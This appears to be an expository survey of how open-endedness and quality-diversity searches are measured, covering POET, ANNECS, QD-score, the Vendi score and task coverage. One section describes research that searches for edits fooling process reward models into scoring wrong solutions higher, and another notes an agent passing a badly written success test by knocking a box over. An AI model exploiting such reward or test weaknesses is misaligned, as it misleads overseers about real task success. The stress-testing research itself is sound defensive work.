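Novelty here measures how much terrains differ in their settings, such as the range of gap widths, so it is genetic rather than behavioural. Two terrains can be far apart by this measure even if the same way of walking handles both.

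For training, POET uses an evolution strategy. It makes n = 512 slightly altered copies of a network with weights θ, runs them all, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well:

> θ ← θ + α · (1 / nσ) · [E(θ + σε₁) · ε₁ + … + E(θ + σεₙ) · εₙ]

Each εᵢ is a random direction in the space of weights, σ sets the size of the alterations, E is the score on the terrain, and α sets the step size. In practice, the method replaces each score with its rank to reduce noise. Any other learning method could replace this one.

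### Does the detour through other terrains help?

Wang and colleagues first used POET's evolution strategy to train new agents from scratch on terrains that POET had created and solved. They made five attempts per terrain, each with up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough hills, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on a staircase with very large steps and 19.2 on a mixed course. The agents had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stand still, because falling costs 100 points. All five scores are below POET's lower limit of 50, so POET would have rejected a new terrain if the agent copied to it had scored this low.

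The second comparison used a curriculum that started with flat ground and raised the obstacle settings a little at a time towards those of a target terrain that POET had solved. An agent moved on to the next terrain when it scored 200, the same score that allows a POET terrain to reproduce. Wang and colleagues graded the targets by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 units wide and roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values in a standard difficult version of the walking task are 2, 3 and 1. The curriculum often reached targets that met one condition but failed on those that met two or three.

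The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the targets were all terrains that it had already solved. POET can't be directed toward a course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to reach one. Each curriculum run got as many training steps as POET had used along the target's line of descent, including steps that reached it through transfers. That count leaves out the steps POET used on branches that led nowhere, which it had to explore because the useful branches couldn't be identified beforehand. Each of the three POET runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The experiment therefore shows that a direct curriculum fails when given as many steps as the line of descent, but not that POET reaches these terrains with the least computation.

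The evidence for transfer is stronger, because Wang and colleagues ran POET without it. In three runs without transfer, POET solved no terrain that met all three conditions. They also drew 1,000 random terrains from each difficulty level and measured the distance from each to the nearest terrain a run had solved. These distances were significantly shorter for runs with transfer.

Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019), in *POET*, describe a case where a harder task was a stepping stone to a better solution of an easier one. On the original flat ground, an agent learned to shuffle along in a crouch and scored 298. A child terrain with small stumps inherited the agent, which kept tripping and scored 207. After several hundred more steps, it had learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. It was then transferred back to the flat ground, where further training raised its score to 349. The crouching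 agent reached only 309 after long training on flat ground without transfers. Few people would choose this order of tasks when designing a curriculum.

In POET, about half of the attempted transfers replaced the resident agent, but scores vary from trial to trial, so some visitors won by luck. A stricter rule in 2020 required a visitor to beat the best of the resident's five most recent scores, both before and after one training step. Replacements fell from 50% to 22% of attempts, and POET still produced terrains as difficult and varied as before, with about 20% less computation.

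### Enhanced POET: comparing terrains by who does well on them

POET's original terrain settings let it widen a gap, up to a maximum, but not create a type of obstacle that nobody listed. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaces the settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. NEAT evolves these networks from simple to complex, so the ground is flat or sloping at first and can later take almost any shape.

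This creates a problem for the novelty ranking. There is no longer a short list of settings to compare, and two networks with very different weights may draw almost the same hill. The solution is to describe each terrain by how the agents perform on it:

1. Run all current and archived agents on the terrain.
2. Cut off very low and very high scores, so that differences among agents that plainly fail or plainly succeed don't count.
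3. Replace the scores with ranks and rescale them to run from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Measure the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists of ranks.

For example, suppose there are three agents, and scores below 50 or above 300 are cut off at those values:

| Terrain | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Rescaled ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 340 | 280 | 120 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Low hills | 260 | 210 | 70 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
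| Stumps | 60 | 150 | 240 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The hills are harder than the flat ground, but the agents rank in the same order on both, so the distance between the two terrains is 0. On the stumps the agents rank in the opposite order, so the distance from the flat ground is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. C might be an agent that walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

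The calculation doesn't depend on anything specific to walking, so it could also compare mazes or exam questions, provided there are agents to test on them. In effect, the method gives each task a behaviour descriptor, but that descriptor depends on the agents. If they all walk the same way, they will rank in nearly the same order on every terrain, and terrains that would challenge a different kind of agent will get similar descriptors.

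On the old obstacle courses, the new measure led to terrains as varied and difficult as the hand-made one did, but took 82% more computation. Wang and colleagues consider the extra computation reasonable, since the hand-made measure suited those courses perfectly and the new one also works elsewhere.

They also repeated the comparison with direct training on 15 terrains, choosing the one with the lowest starting score from the early, middle and late parts of each of five runs. Besides the evolution strategy, they tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and a curriculum that raised the ground from flat to its full height in steps of 2%. With the same amount of computation as POET, direct training and the curriculum could both solve early terrains but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. Direct training solved none of the late terrains.

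### Counting instead of measuring a share

With a grid archive, one can report coverage to show how much of the space a run has explored. The original POET allowed something close to this for terrains, because every setting had a maximum and one could sample terrains at random from the whole range. Enhanced POET doesn't, because the networks that generate its terrains can keep growing. The space of terrains is therefore unlimited, and any finite number of discoveries is a vanishing share of it. A grid over the lists of ranks wouldn't help either, because each list gets longer whenever a new agent joins.

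Wang and colleagues therefore use a count, ANNECS, short for the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A terrain adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When the system creates it, it is neither too hard nor too easy, measured against every agent the run has produced so far.
- The system later solves it.

The first condition excludes terrains that earlier agents could handle, including agents no longer in the population. The second excludes impossible terrains, such as a cliff that no walker of this size could climb. If a run creates 100 terrains, 30 are too easy for some archived agent, and no agent ever solves another 20, the count is 50.

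The count doesn't measure how different the terrains are. A system could keep raising the count by making each hill slightly steeper than the last, for as long as its agents kept learning. The count therefore needs to be read alongside evidence of variety, such as the family tree of one Enhanced POET run, which has many deep branches.

The 2020 experiments compared five runs of Enhanced POET with five of the original. The number of new terrains found and solved rose at a similar pace at first, but the original levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET kept finding and solving new ones until the runs ended at 60,000, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to its new method of generating terrain. Enhanced POET also changed the novelty measure and the transfer rule, but their explanation is likely because neither change made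 the terrains more varied or more difficult when they tested the two separately on the old courses.

### Environments written by language models

An obstacle course is a strip of ground, however its terrain is generated, and a walker with a fixed body can cross only a limited variety of them. Computer programs can describe many more kinds of task. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune had a language model write the environments as code.

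The system keeps an archive of earlier tasks, including some that agents failed to learn. A language model reads a selection of them and describes a new task in ordinary language. The task should be learnable but not too similar to the others. A model then writes the task's program, including the simulated world, reward and success test. In another call, a model judges whether the result is interestingly different from the most similar tasks in the archive. If it is, an agent trains on it by reinforcement learning, and the system adds the outcome to the archive to inform later proposals.

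The language model's judgement replaces POET's novelty ranking. The distance between two lists of ranks can be large for a trivial reason, such as a patch of uneven ground that happens to trip up one particular agent. A language model can reject such a task as uninteresting. But its judgement of what is interesting is learned from human writing, so it may overlook stepping stones that people would also overlook, such as the ancestors of Picbreeder's skull image.

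Code also brings a risk that obstacle courses didn't have, because a model writes the success test and that test may accept the wrong behaviour. If the task is to push a box through a door and the test checks only that the box has moved, an agent can pass by knocking the box over. A count like ANNECS would then include a task that no agent has solved.

The same approach works when the agents are language models and the tasks are questions. A later section describes one such system, by Dai and colleagues.

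### Are these systems open-ended?

Wang and colleagues call Enhanced POET a definitive demonstration of open-endedness. Taken literally, an open-ended process never runs out of new things to produce. If A(t) is the number of new tasks it has created and solved by time t, this means:

> for every number N, there is a time t at which A(t) > N.

No finite run can establish that, because a curve that is still rising when the run ends may level off later. Someone who had stopped both versions of POET after 15,000 iterations, for example, would have had little reason to expect that one version's curve was about to level off.

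The definition is also a poor guide to what people want. It includes a process whose discoveries become ever rarer, with A(t) growing like the logarithm of t, even if the next discovery is a century away, but it excludes a process that stops permanently after a billion discoveries.

A finite run can still settle narrower questions, such as how long a system keeps producing tasks that its earlier agents couldn't handle, and whether it does so for longer than another system. With controls like those for POET, it can also show that direct training can't solve the late tasks. That result counters the suspicion that such a search is little more than a random walk, since a random walk would be unlikely to produce skills that direct training can't.

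A slowdown is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues say that Enhanced POET slowed after 30,000 iterations because harder terrains take longer to train on, not because there was nothing left to find. That is plausible, but they don't report the supporting data. They also expect the count to stop rising once the walker has in effect mastered every passable course. They think this limit comes from the obstacle courses and that the algorithm itself has none. Testing that view would require a richer world, and the result would again apply only to the length of the run.

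Checklists of requirements don't settle the matter either. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, discusses a 2019 paper by Hintze on a simple evolving program that supposedly meets every requirement anyone has proposed. Hintze concluded that complexity and diversity are what matter and that researchers should focus on defining them properly. ANNECS measures neither directly. It counts tasks that are new to every earlier agent and that a later one learns to solve, and a simple program can't produce a supply of such tasks merely by running for a long time.

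## Archive coverage and the QD-score

Archive coverage is a simple fraction:

> coverage = filled cells / all cells.

An archive with 12 of its 16 cells filled has a coverage of 75%. Some researchers report the number of filled cells instead, as *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does. A count is the only option if the space has no known size, so Enhanced POET's terrains needed one like ANNECS.

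Coverage doesn't depend on quality. A cell counts as filled whether its robot walks well or falls over at once. Pugh and colleagues therefore proposed the QD-score, which they define in *Quality Diversity* as

> QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ,

where t is the number of cells and Qᵢ is the quality of the elite in cell i, or 0 if the cell is empty.

In the small maze, a perfect archive would have a QD-score of 1,024,000, with a solution worth 1,000 in each of the 1,024 cells. Most runs of MAP-Elites with the direction descriptor scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000. The three runs that filled the grid with robots stuck near the start scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Coverage was 100% in all three, so the problem was visible only in the QD-score.

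If a robot with quality −50 enters an empty cell, the QD-score falls by 50, even though the archive has gained an agent. Researchers therefore shift all qualities so that none is negative. The 2022 benchmark also divides by the range, so each quality f becomes (f − min) / (max − min). The minimum and maximum must be the same for every archive in a comparison, because otherwise an archive of uniformly poor agents could score as well as an archive of good ones.

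### Two archives on a small grid

Suppose two searches share a 4 × 4 grid. Archive A fills 12 cells with agents of quality 0.3, and archive B fills 6 cells with agents of quality 0.9:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | B | A | A and B | empty |
| **Row 2** | A | A and B | A | A |
| **Row 3** | A | A and B | A and B | A |
| **Row 4** | empty | A | A | B |

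A has a coverage of 75% and a QD-score of 12 × 0.3 = 3.6. B has a lower coverage of 37.5% but a higher QD-score of 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Someone who wants to see what kinds of behaviour are possible would prefer A, and someone who needs a few agents that work would prefer B.

The QD-score also depends on where zero lies on the quality scale. Adding a constant c to every quality raises A's score by 12c and B's by 6c. At c = 0.3 the two archives tie at 7.2, and at c = 1 A leads 15.6 to 11.4. Shifting all qualities upwards to remove negative values therefore gives more weight to coverage, and a large enough shift can reverse a ranking.

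*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) separates quality from coverage by plotting the share of cells whose elite reaches each possible quality threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the share is 75% for A and 37.5% for B. At 0.5, it is 0% for A and still 37.5% for B. If qualities start at zero, the area under the curve equals the QD-score divided by the number of cells, here 0.225 for A and about 0.34 for B. The curve contains all the information in the QD-score and also shows whether a high score comes from many mediocre agents or a few good ones.

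Now merge each block of four neighbouring cells into one, which leaves a 2 × 2 grid. Both archives have at least one agent in every block:

| Grid | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | QD-score of A | QD-score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 75% | 37.5% | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 2 × 2 | 100% | 100% | 1.2 | 3.6 |

A no longer leads in coverage, although neither archive has changed. If B's six agents had all been in the top two blocks, B would have covered only half of the coarse grid and A would still lead. The result depends on how an archive's agents are spread out as well as on how many cells they fill.

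### Resolution and unreachable cells

Cell size can affect the search as well as the measurement. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) compared CMA-ME, the method that adapts a Gaussian distribution of children, with two versions of MAP-Elites on an artificial task. CMA-ME outperformed both on a 500 × 500 archive but not on a 100 × 100 archive. CMA-ME restarts when its children stop improving the archive. Children from the same batch land in different cells on the fine grid, but on the coarse grid they often land in the same cell, so few of them count as improvements and CMA-ME restarts too often.

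The version of MAP-Elites that moves children along the line between two elites had lower coverage on the finer grid, as expected with 25 times as many cells to fill. A coverage figure therefore means little without the number of cells, and a ranking of algorithms is more convincing if it holds at several grid resolutions.

Unreachable cells also lower coverage. If a grid has 1,000 cells but agents can reach only 400 of them, a search that fills 360 has 36% coverage, although it has filled 90% of the reachable cells. This doesn't change the ranking of two methods on the same grid, because the denominator is the same for both. But 36% coverage on one task isn't necessarily a worse result than 60% on another, and it doesn't mean that the search could still fill the other 64% of the cells.

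Similarly, the highest possible QD-score may be unknown. In Pugh and colleagues' two large mazes, for many of the direction patterns, no robot could reach the exit within the time limit. The highest possible score was therefore below 1,024,000, but nobody knew by how much.

### Comparing methods with different descriptors

Comparing coverage across different descriptors requires projecting every method's agents onto one common grid. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) does this for learned descriptors, measuring coverage on a hand-defined grid.

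Archives without cells need to be projected onto a common grid even if they use the same descriptor. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out that adding up the quality of every stored agent would favour clusters in high-quality regions. For example, 100 near-copies of a robot with quality 0.9 would score 90, while 50 distinct robots with the same quality would score 45. On a common grid, the near-copies share a cell and count once.

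The common grid can keep its agents throughout the run or start empty at each measurement. If it keeps them, a method gets credit for agents that it found and then lost. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues empty the grid each time, so their figures include only agents the method still holds. Even then, projecting onto a common grid favors methods that searched with that grid's descriptor over those that didn't.

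*Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) scores a population without dividing descriptor space into cells. Each agent contributes a value at every point in the space, proportional to its quality and decreasing with distance from the agent. The Soft QD Score takes the largest contribution at each point and integrates it over the whole space, so a second agent close to the first adds little, while one in a sparsely covered region can add a lot. As σ, the distance scale of this decrease, approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid, apart from a constant factor. The user still has to choose σ, which plays much the same role as cell size.

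### Lucky evaluations

All these measures depend on the recorded quality and descriptor being accurate. In many tasks both vary from trial to trial, because sensors are imprecise or the robot starts in a slightly different position. MAP-Elites normally evaluates each agent once and keeps the best result. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes how the archive then fills with agents that were lucky in their single evaluation.

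Luck can raise the recorded quality above the true quality. Suppose a robot's true quality is 100, and single trials vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. If the search tries 1,000 near-copies once each, the archive will typically record a best score of about 132. A better robot that scores its true quality of 120 then can't take the cell.

Luck can also put an agent in the wrong cell. Suppose a robot usually stops in one cell but slides into the next in one trial out of 20. If the next cell is empty, the first copy that slides will fill it. Coverage goes up, although the archive holds the same robot twice. Agents with more variable behaviour can enter more cells this way, so MAP-Elites tends to favour unreliable agents.

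Flageat and Cully correct the figures by re-evaluating the finished archive:

1. Run every stored agent another 512 times.
2. Take the median of its quality and of each number in its descriptor.
3. Put the agents into a new, empty archive according to these medians.
4. Calculate coverage and the QD-score from the new archive.

Earlier studies ran each agent in the archive another 50 times and averaged the results. These extra runs only measure the result, so they don't count towards the search's budget. The relative drop in the QD-score when it is recalculated from the averages indicates how much of the original score was luck. For example, a fall from 10,000 to 6,000 is a drop of 40%.

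They tested seven methods on four simulated tasks: an arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The first two tasks had random measurement errors, and the other two had varying starting positions. MAP-Elites overestimated its archives more than almost any other method. Even a version that only generated random agents had a smaller loss on three of the four tasks, and its corrected QD-score was also higher on the walker. MAP-Elites keeps making small changes to its elites, so it tries many similar agents until one scores well by chance.

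Evaluating each new agent several times and storing the average, the obvious remedy, did worse than plain MAP-Elites when the budget was small. On two tasks it did no better even with larger budgets. Flageat and Cully think averaging blocks exploration, because early walkers are unreliable but can still be stepping stones.

It worked better to admit unproven agents and reconsider their places later. On three tasks the best method was Deep-Grid, which keeps several agents in each cell and lets any newcomer replace any of them, so an agent that scored well by luck doesn't keep its place for long. On the four-legged robot, the hardest task, two other methods did best once the budget was large enough. They re-evaluate the whole archive in every generation and move an agent to another cell if its average has shifted there.

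A corrected archive can still misrepresent agents that behave inconsistently. Suppose a robot stops at the left end of a corridor in half its trials and at the right end in the other half. Its average position is in the middle, where it never stops. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) therefore measures the probability that an agent lands in the cell of its average descriptor, and sums this over the archive. The corridor robot would contribute 0, while a robot that always stops in the same cell would contribute 1.

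### Archive size, spread and the Vendi score

Archive size is the number of stored agents. In a grid with one elite per cell, it equals the number of filled cells, but an archive without cells can grow without covering more of a common grid.

Spread measures how far apart the agents are, often as the average distance between pairs. It can fall while size and coverage rise. Suppose an archive contains two agents, at 0 and 1 on a line, so the average distance is 1. Adding an agent at 0.5 fills a gap but lowers the average over the three pairs to (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67. For texts, researchers usually measure semantic spread, which is the spread of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning.

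Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, developed a measure that needs neither cells nor an average over pairs. They object to counting filled cells because someone has to pick the cell size. Their measure takes a similarity function, which is 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. Let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of n items, and let λ₁ to λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n, which are never negative and add up to 1. Then

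> Vendi score = exp(−[λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λₙ log λₙ]),

where 0 · log 0 counts as 0. The expression in brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues. Ecologists use the same formula with the shares of different species in place of the eigenvalues.

The score is an effective number of different items. Suppose 100 robots form four equal groups, identical within each group and completely different between groups. Four eigenvalues are then 1/4 and the rest are 0, so the score is 4. For two robots with similarity 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is about 1.75, between the 1 for identical robots and the 2 for completely different ones.

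With equal groups like these, the Vendi score and the average dissimilarity of all pairs behave very differently:

| Number of groups | Vendi score | Average dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.99 |

Going from 8 groups to 100 hardly changes the average dissimilarity, because most pairs already consisted of different robots.

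Unlike coverage, the Vendi score can fall when the archive gains an agent. An archive containing a walker and a hopper with similarity 0 has a score of 2. Adding two more copies of the walker lowers the score to about 1.75, although the archive still contains both original agents. The score also doesn't show which kinds of agent are missing, whereas a grid does. It doesn't depend on quality, so Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting it together with a quality measure.

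Lin and colleagues report coverage and the Vendi score side by side. They calculate similarity with a Gaussian function of the distance between two descriptors, so they still have to choose how quickly similarity decreases with distance. If the function is too narrow, every agent counts as different and the score equals the archive size.

### When the measures disagree

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) measured size, coverage and semantic spread in the same runs. The system searches a fixed pool for items to recommend, such as companies to buy or papers to read, and writes a reason for each. The same item can enter the archive several times with different reasons.

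Each run starts with 10 recommendations and makes 1,000 more. A language model writes a reason for an item, usually by adapting or combining reasons already in the archive. Another model compares the recommendation with its three nearest neighbours and admits it if it is novel. A recommendation that isn't novel replaces its nearest neighbour only if it wins a blind comparison between the two.

To measure coverage, Ishida and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and laid a 25 × 25 grid over them. Spread was the average dissimilarity of the full embeddings. They compared the complete system with a simple version that chose items at random and didn't show the model any earlier reasons. These are two of the results with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the writer, averaged over five runs:

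| Task | Version | Archive size | Coverage | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies for Disney to buy | simple | 143 | 19% | 0.326 |
| Companies for Disney to buy | complete | 262 | 27% | 0.318 |
| Papers for a researcher | simple | 468 | 39% | 0.489 |
| Papers for a researcher | complete | 353 | 30% | 0.523 |

For Disney, the complete system's archive was nearly twice as large and covered more cells but had slightly less spread. For the researcher, its archive was smaller and covered fewer cells but had more spread. Whether the complete system produced more variety therefore depends on whether variety is measured by archive size and coverage or by spread.

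Spread changed little after about the first 100 evaluations, while the archive kept growing until the end of the runs. Ishida and colleagues think this is probably because the search uses a language model to judge novelty and sets no minimum distance between embeddings, so new recommendations can give distinct reasons within the region that the archive already spans. Average dissimilarity is also poor at detecting this kind of growth, as the table of groups shows. The search may therefore have kept finding new reasons after spread levelled off, but the archive's growth doesn't prove that those reasons were useful, since a more lenient judge would have produced a larger archive.

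The numbers also depend on the embedding. When Ishida and colleagues repeated the Disney task with a different embedding model, the simple version's spread rose from about 0.33 to 0.52. They conclude that spread and coverage are comparable only within one embedding space. Even within one space, adding another method can change every method's coverage, because they fitted each grid to the combined archives of the methods compared.

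*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to evolve programs. The system requests up to seven different programs in each call. It raises the number by two after three rounds in a row with no replacement in any archive cell, and lowers it by two if all three rounds bring a replacement. Compared with three other systems at equal spending on model calls, it found the best solution in 15 of 16 combinations of task and model.

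Yang and colleagues also tracked the archive on one task, packing 26 circles into a square. The number of occupied cells rose quickly and then fluctuated, while the average quality of the elites stayed about the same. In plain MAP-Elites with a fixed grid, coverage can't fall, because a filled cell stays filled. A falling count means that the system also removes programs or reassigns them to other cells. The final count may therefore be lower than the number of kinds of program the search found.

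Yang and colleagues interpret the stable average as a sign that the search was refining and maintaining its existing programs. The stable average is better evidence of maintenance than of refinement, because refinement should raise the average unless new, weaker programs offset the gains.

### What coverage can guarantee

Coverage has a different role when the archive contains failures, because it may indicate how much danger remains after they are fixed. Suppose a search for a system's weaknesses has filled 96% of the cells, and engineers have fixed every weakness it found. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) examines when it follows that at most a small danger remains.

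A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution, for example to a mathematics problem. Developers use these scores to choose between answers or to train other models. Shihab and Afrin used MAP-Elites to search for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. They measured the severity of a failure by the rise in score, and each cell of the archive holds the most severe edit of its kind.

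They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- **Visitation coverage** is the share of cells in which the search evaluated at least one candidate.
- **Exploit coverage** is the share in which it found a failure.
- **Robustness coverage** is the share for which, after a repair, there is a proven upper limit on the severity of any failure.

A search gives only a lower limit on how severe the failures in each cell can be. It may have missed a failure in a cell with none recorded, or a worse failure than the one stored. Fixing the stored example therefore doesn't make the cell safe, and a new search that finds nothing is only evidence that it is.

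Their finite-cell theorem describes what robustness coverage does guarantee. Suppose there are M cells and a proof that severity is at most ε in a share ρ of them after the repair. Let U be the worst severity in the remaining cells before the repair, and let ζ be the largest increase that the repair caused in any of those cells. Then, after the repair:

> worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U + ζ
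>
> average severity ≤ ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · (U + ζ)
>
> share of cells with severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ

The proof uses two bounds: severity is at most ε in the repaired cells and at most U + ζ in the others. For example, if ρ = 0.9, ε = 0.02, U = 0.8 and ζ = 0, at most 10% of the cells can exceed 0.02, and the average severity is at most 0.018 + 0.08 = 0.098. But the worst failure may still have a severity of 0.8.

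A higher ρ lowers the limits on the average and on the share of bad cells, but ρ doesn't appear in the limit on the worst case. Shihab and Afrin prove that no formula based on ρ alone could lower that limit. Suppose every cell starts with severity g, and a repair reduces all but one to zero. The last cell still has severity g, however many cells there are. So the worst remaining severity can't be limited to (1 − ρ) · g, or to any other formula that gives less than g whenever ρ is below 1.

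They illustrated this on an artificial 24 × 24 grid of 576 cells with known severities. A few regions were severe, most were harmless, and the worst cell had severity 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and at each checkpoint they set the severity of every cell it had found to a floor of 0.0167. The last column gives the value the false rule would predict, including this floor.

| Evaluations | Coverage | Worst remaining severity | False rule |
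|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.197 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Between 55% and 82% coverage, the worst severity didn't change. At 96%, about 23 cells were left, and one of them had a severity of 0.616, more than ten times what the false rule predicts. The experiment doesn't test whether training can repair a real model, because Shihab and Afrin overwrote the severities.

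Limiting the worst case requires knowing how far any possible failure can be from one that somebody has checked. Let B be the set of checked failures, and let r be the largest distance from any possible failure to its nearest member of B. Suppose severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every checked failure has severity at most ε after the repair. Then

> worst severity ≤ ε + L · r.

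With ε = 0.02, L = 2 and r = 0.1, no failure can have a severity above 0.22. Checking more examples lowers this bound only if it reduces r, so a thousand checks in one corner of the space may leave it unchanged.

L and r are difficult to find. The largest rate of change in a set of examples is only a lower limit on L. The distance must also account for everything that affects severity, including the problem being solved, not only the labels that define the cells. When Shihab and Afrin used rough estimates from a real reward model, the formula gave a limit of 0.48 with 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the 25 cells counted as checked, and 0.02 with all 25. They stress that neither number is a real guarantee. The worst failure in the archive they used for these estimates had a severity of 0.294, well below the 0.48 limit.

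The reward-model tests also show that the average and the worst case can improve at different rates. In one comparison, training on failures from the archive reduced the number of problems with a successful edit from 8 out of 54 to between 2 and 4. The highest severity fell less sharply, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212.

MAP-Elites wasn't essential to these results. With only 25 cells and 45 evaluations per problem, trying every cell directly took little compute. This exhaustive search found failures in 48% of the cells, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites, and its failures were slightly more severe on average. A search that looked only for the most severe failure reached far fewer cells. Training on failures from exhaustive or random search also repaired the model at least as well as training on those from MAP-Elites. Shihab and Afrin therefore claim only that an archive is a useful record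 of which kinds of failure people have looked for and found. Testing whether MAP-Elites finds more failures than simpler searches would require a grid too large to enumerate.

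## Task coverage: problems that at least one agent solves

For N language models and Q questions, Dai and colleagues define task coverage, the share of problems that at least one of the models solves, as follows:

> c(q) = (model 1 is right on q) OR (model 2 is right on q) OR … OR (model N is right on q)
>
> task coverage = [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(Q)] / Q

Each c(q) is 1 if at least one model answers q correctly, and 0 otherwise. With skill vectors, task coverage is the number of positions where at least one model has a 1. Archive coverage is the number of filled cells, whether or not the agents in them solve anything.

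### Three models and ten questions

Suppose three models each solve 6 of 10 questions. Their average accuracy is 0.6 whichever questions they solve, but their coverage can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The table also shows majority voting, which succeeds here if at least two of the three models are right.

| Who solves what | Average accuracy | Majority vote | Task coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three solve the same six questions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
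| All three solve four questions, and each solves two more alone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Eight questions have two solvers each, and two have one | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Each model has a 0.6 chance on every question, independently | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.936 |

The last row gives expected values. A question stays unsolved only if all three models fail, which has a probability of 0.4³ = 0.064.

Real question sets mix easy and hard questions, which lowers coverage even if the models' errors are independent. If each of three models is certain to solve five of ten questions and has a 0.2 chance of solving each of the other five, average accuracy is still 0.6, but expected coverage is 0.5 + 0.5 · (1 − 0.8³), or about 0.74.

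Coverage also shows what a whole group of models can't do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine models 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. On 42.1% of them, no model gave the correct answer, so task coverage was 57.9%. Part of the shortfall comes from 419 decisions based on published case reports, where whatever treatment the patient had received was counted as correct. On the 1,586 decisions based on clinical guidelines, the share that no model solved was 35.7%.

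### What another model adds

Adding a model to a team raises coverage by the share of questions that only that model solves. That share can't be negative, so coverage never falls. A given model's share also can't grow as the team gets larger, because new members can only reduce the number of unsolved questions. In the independent example, the first model adds 0.6, the second 0.24, the third 0.096 and a fourth would add about 0.04.

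Coverage is therefore submodular, like the area covered by a set of sensors, and the greedy method's 63% guarantee applies to it too. At each step, the method adds the model that solves the most questions the team has not yet solved. The guarantee is stronger for small teams, because a greedy team of k models covers at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of what the best team of that size would, which is 75% for two models.

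For example, suppose model A solves questions 1 to 6, B solves 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, and C solves 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. If the greedy method selects two models, it picks A first and ends with 8 questions covered, although B and C together would cover all 10.

The guarantee applies only to the questions used to choose the team. A team picked from many candidates usually scores higher on those questions than on new ones. Dai and colleagues therefore choose their teams using tasks written by a language model and measure coverage on separate benchmarks.

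### Many samples from one model

A single language model can also give several different answers, because it normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones. The pass@k metric is the probability that at least one of k answers from the same model is right, averaged over problems. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, that problem contributes

> 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

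Task coverage normally takes one answer from each of N different models, whereas pass@k takes k answers from one model.

Testing k answers once gives a noisy estimate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends drawing a larger number n, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

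> pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers out of 10, the estimate for pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used "coverage" to mean the share of problems that a model solves in at least one attempt, and they allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Five attempts by this model cost less than a third as much as one attempt by GPT-4o and solved more of the issues, 29.6% compared with 24%. More attempts didn't always help, as eight models from the older Pythia family solved none of the problems in a programming contest set, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

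### Guessing

On a question with four options, one random guess is right 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight random guesses is right is

> 1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.90.

Eight models that guess at random would therefore have a coverage of 90%, although their average accuracy would be 25%. Four models that always answer A, B, C and D respectively would reach 100%, and a search that selected models for coverage would favour them.

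Dai and colleagues avoid this by removing the options from four benchmarks of general knowledge, science and reasoning:

1. A language model discards questions that make no sense without the options, such as those beginning "Which of the following".
2. The models answer the remaining questions in their own words, in at most 256 tokens (pieces of words).
3. Another language model, the judge, compares each answer with the correct one and decides whether it is right.

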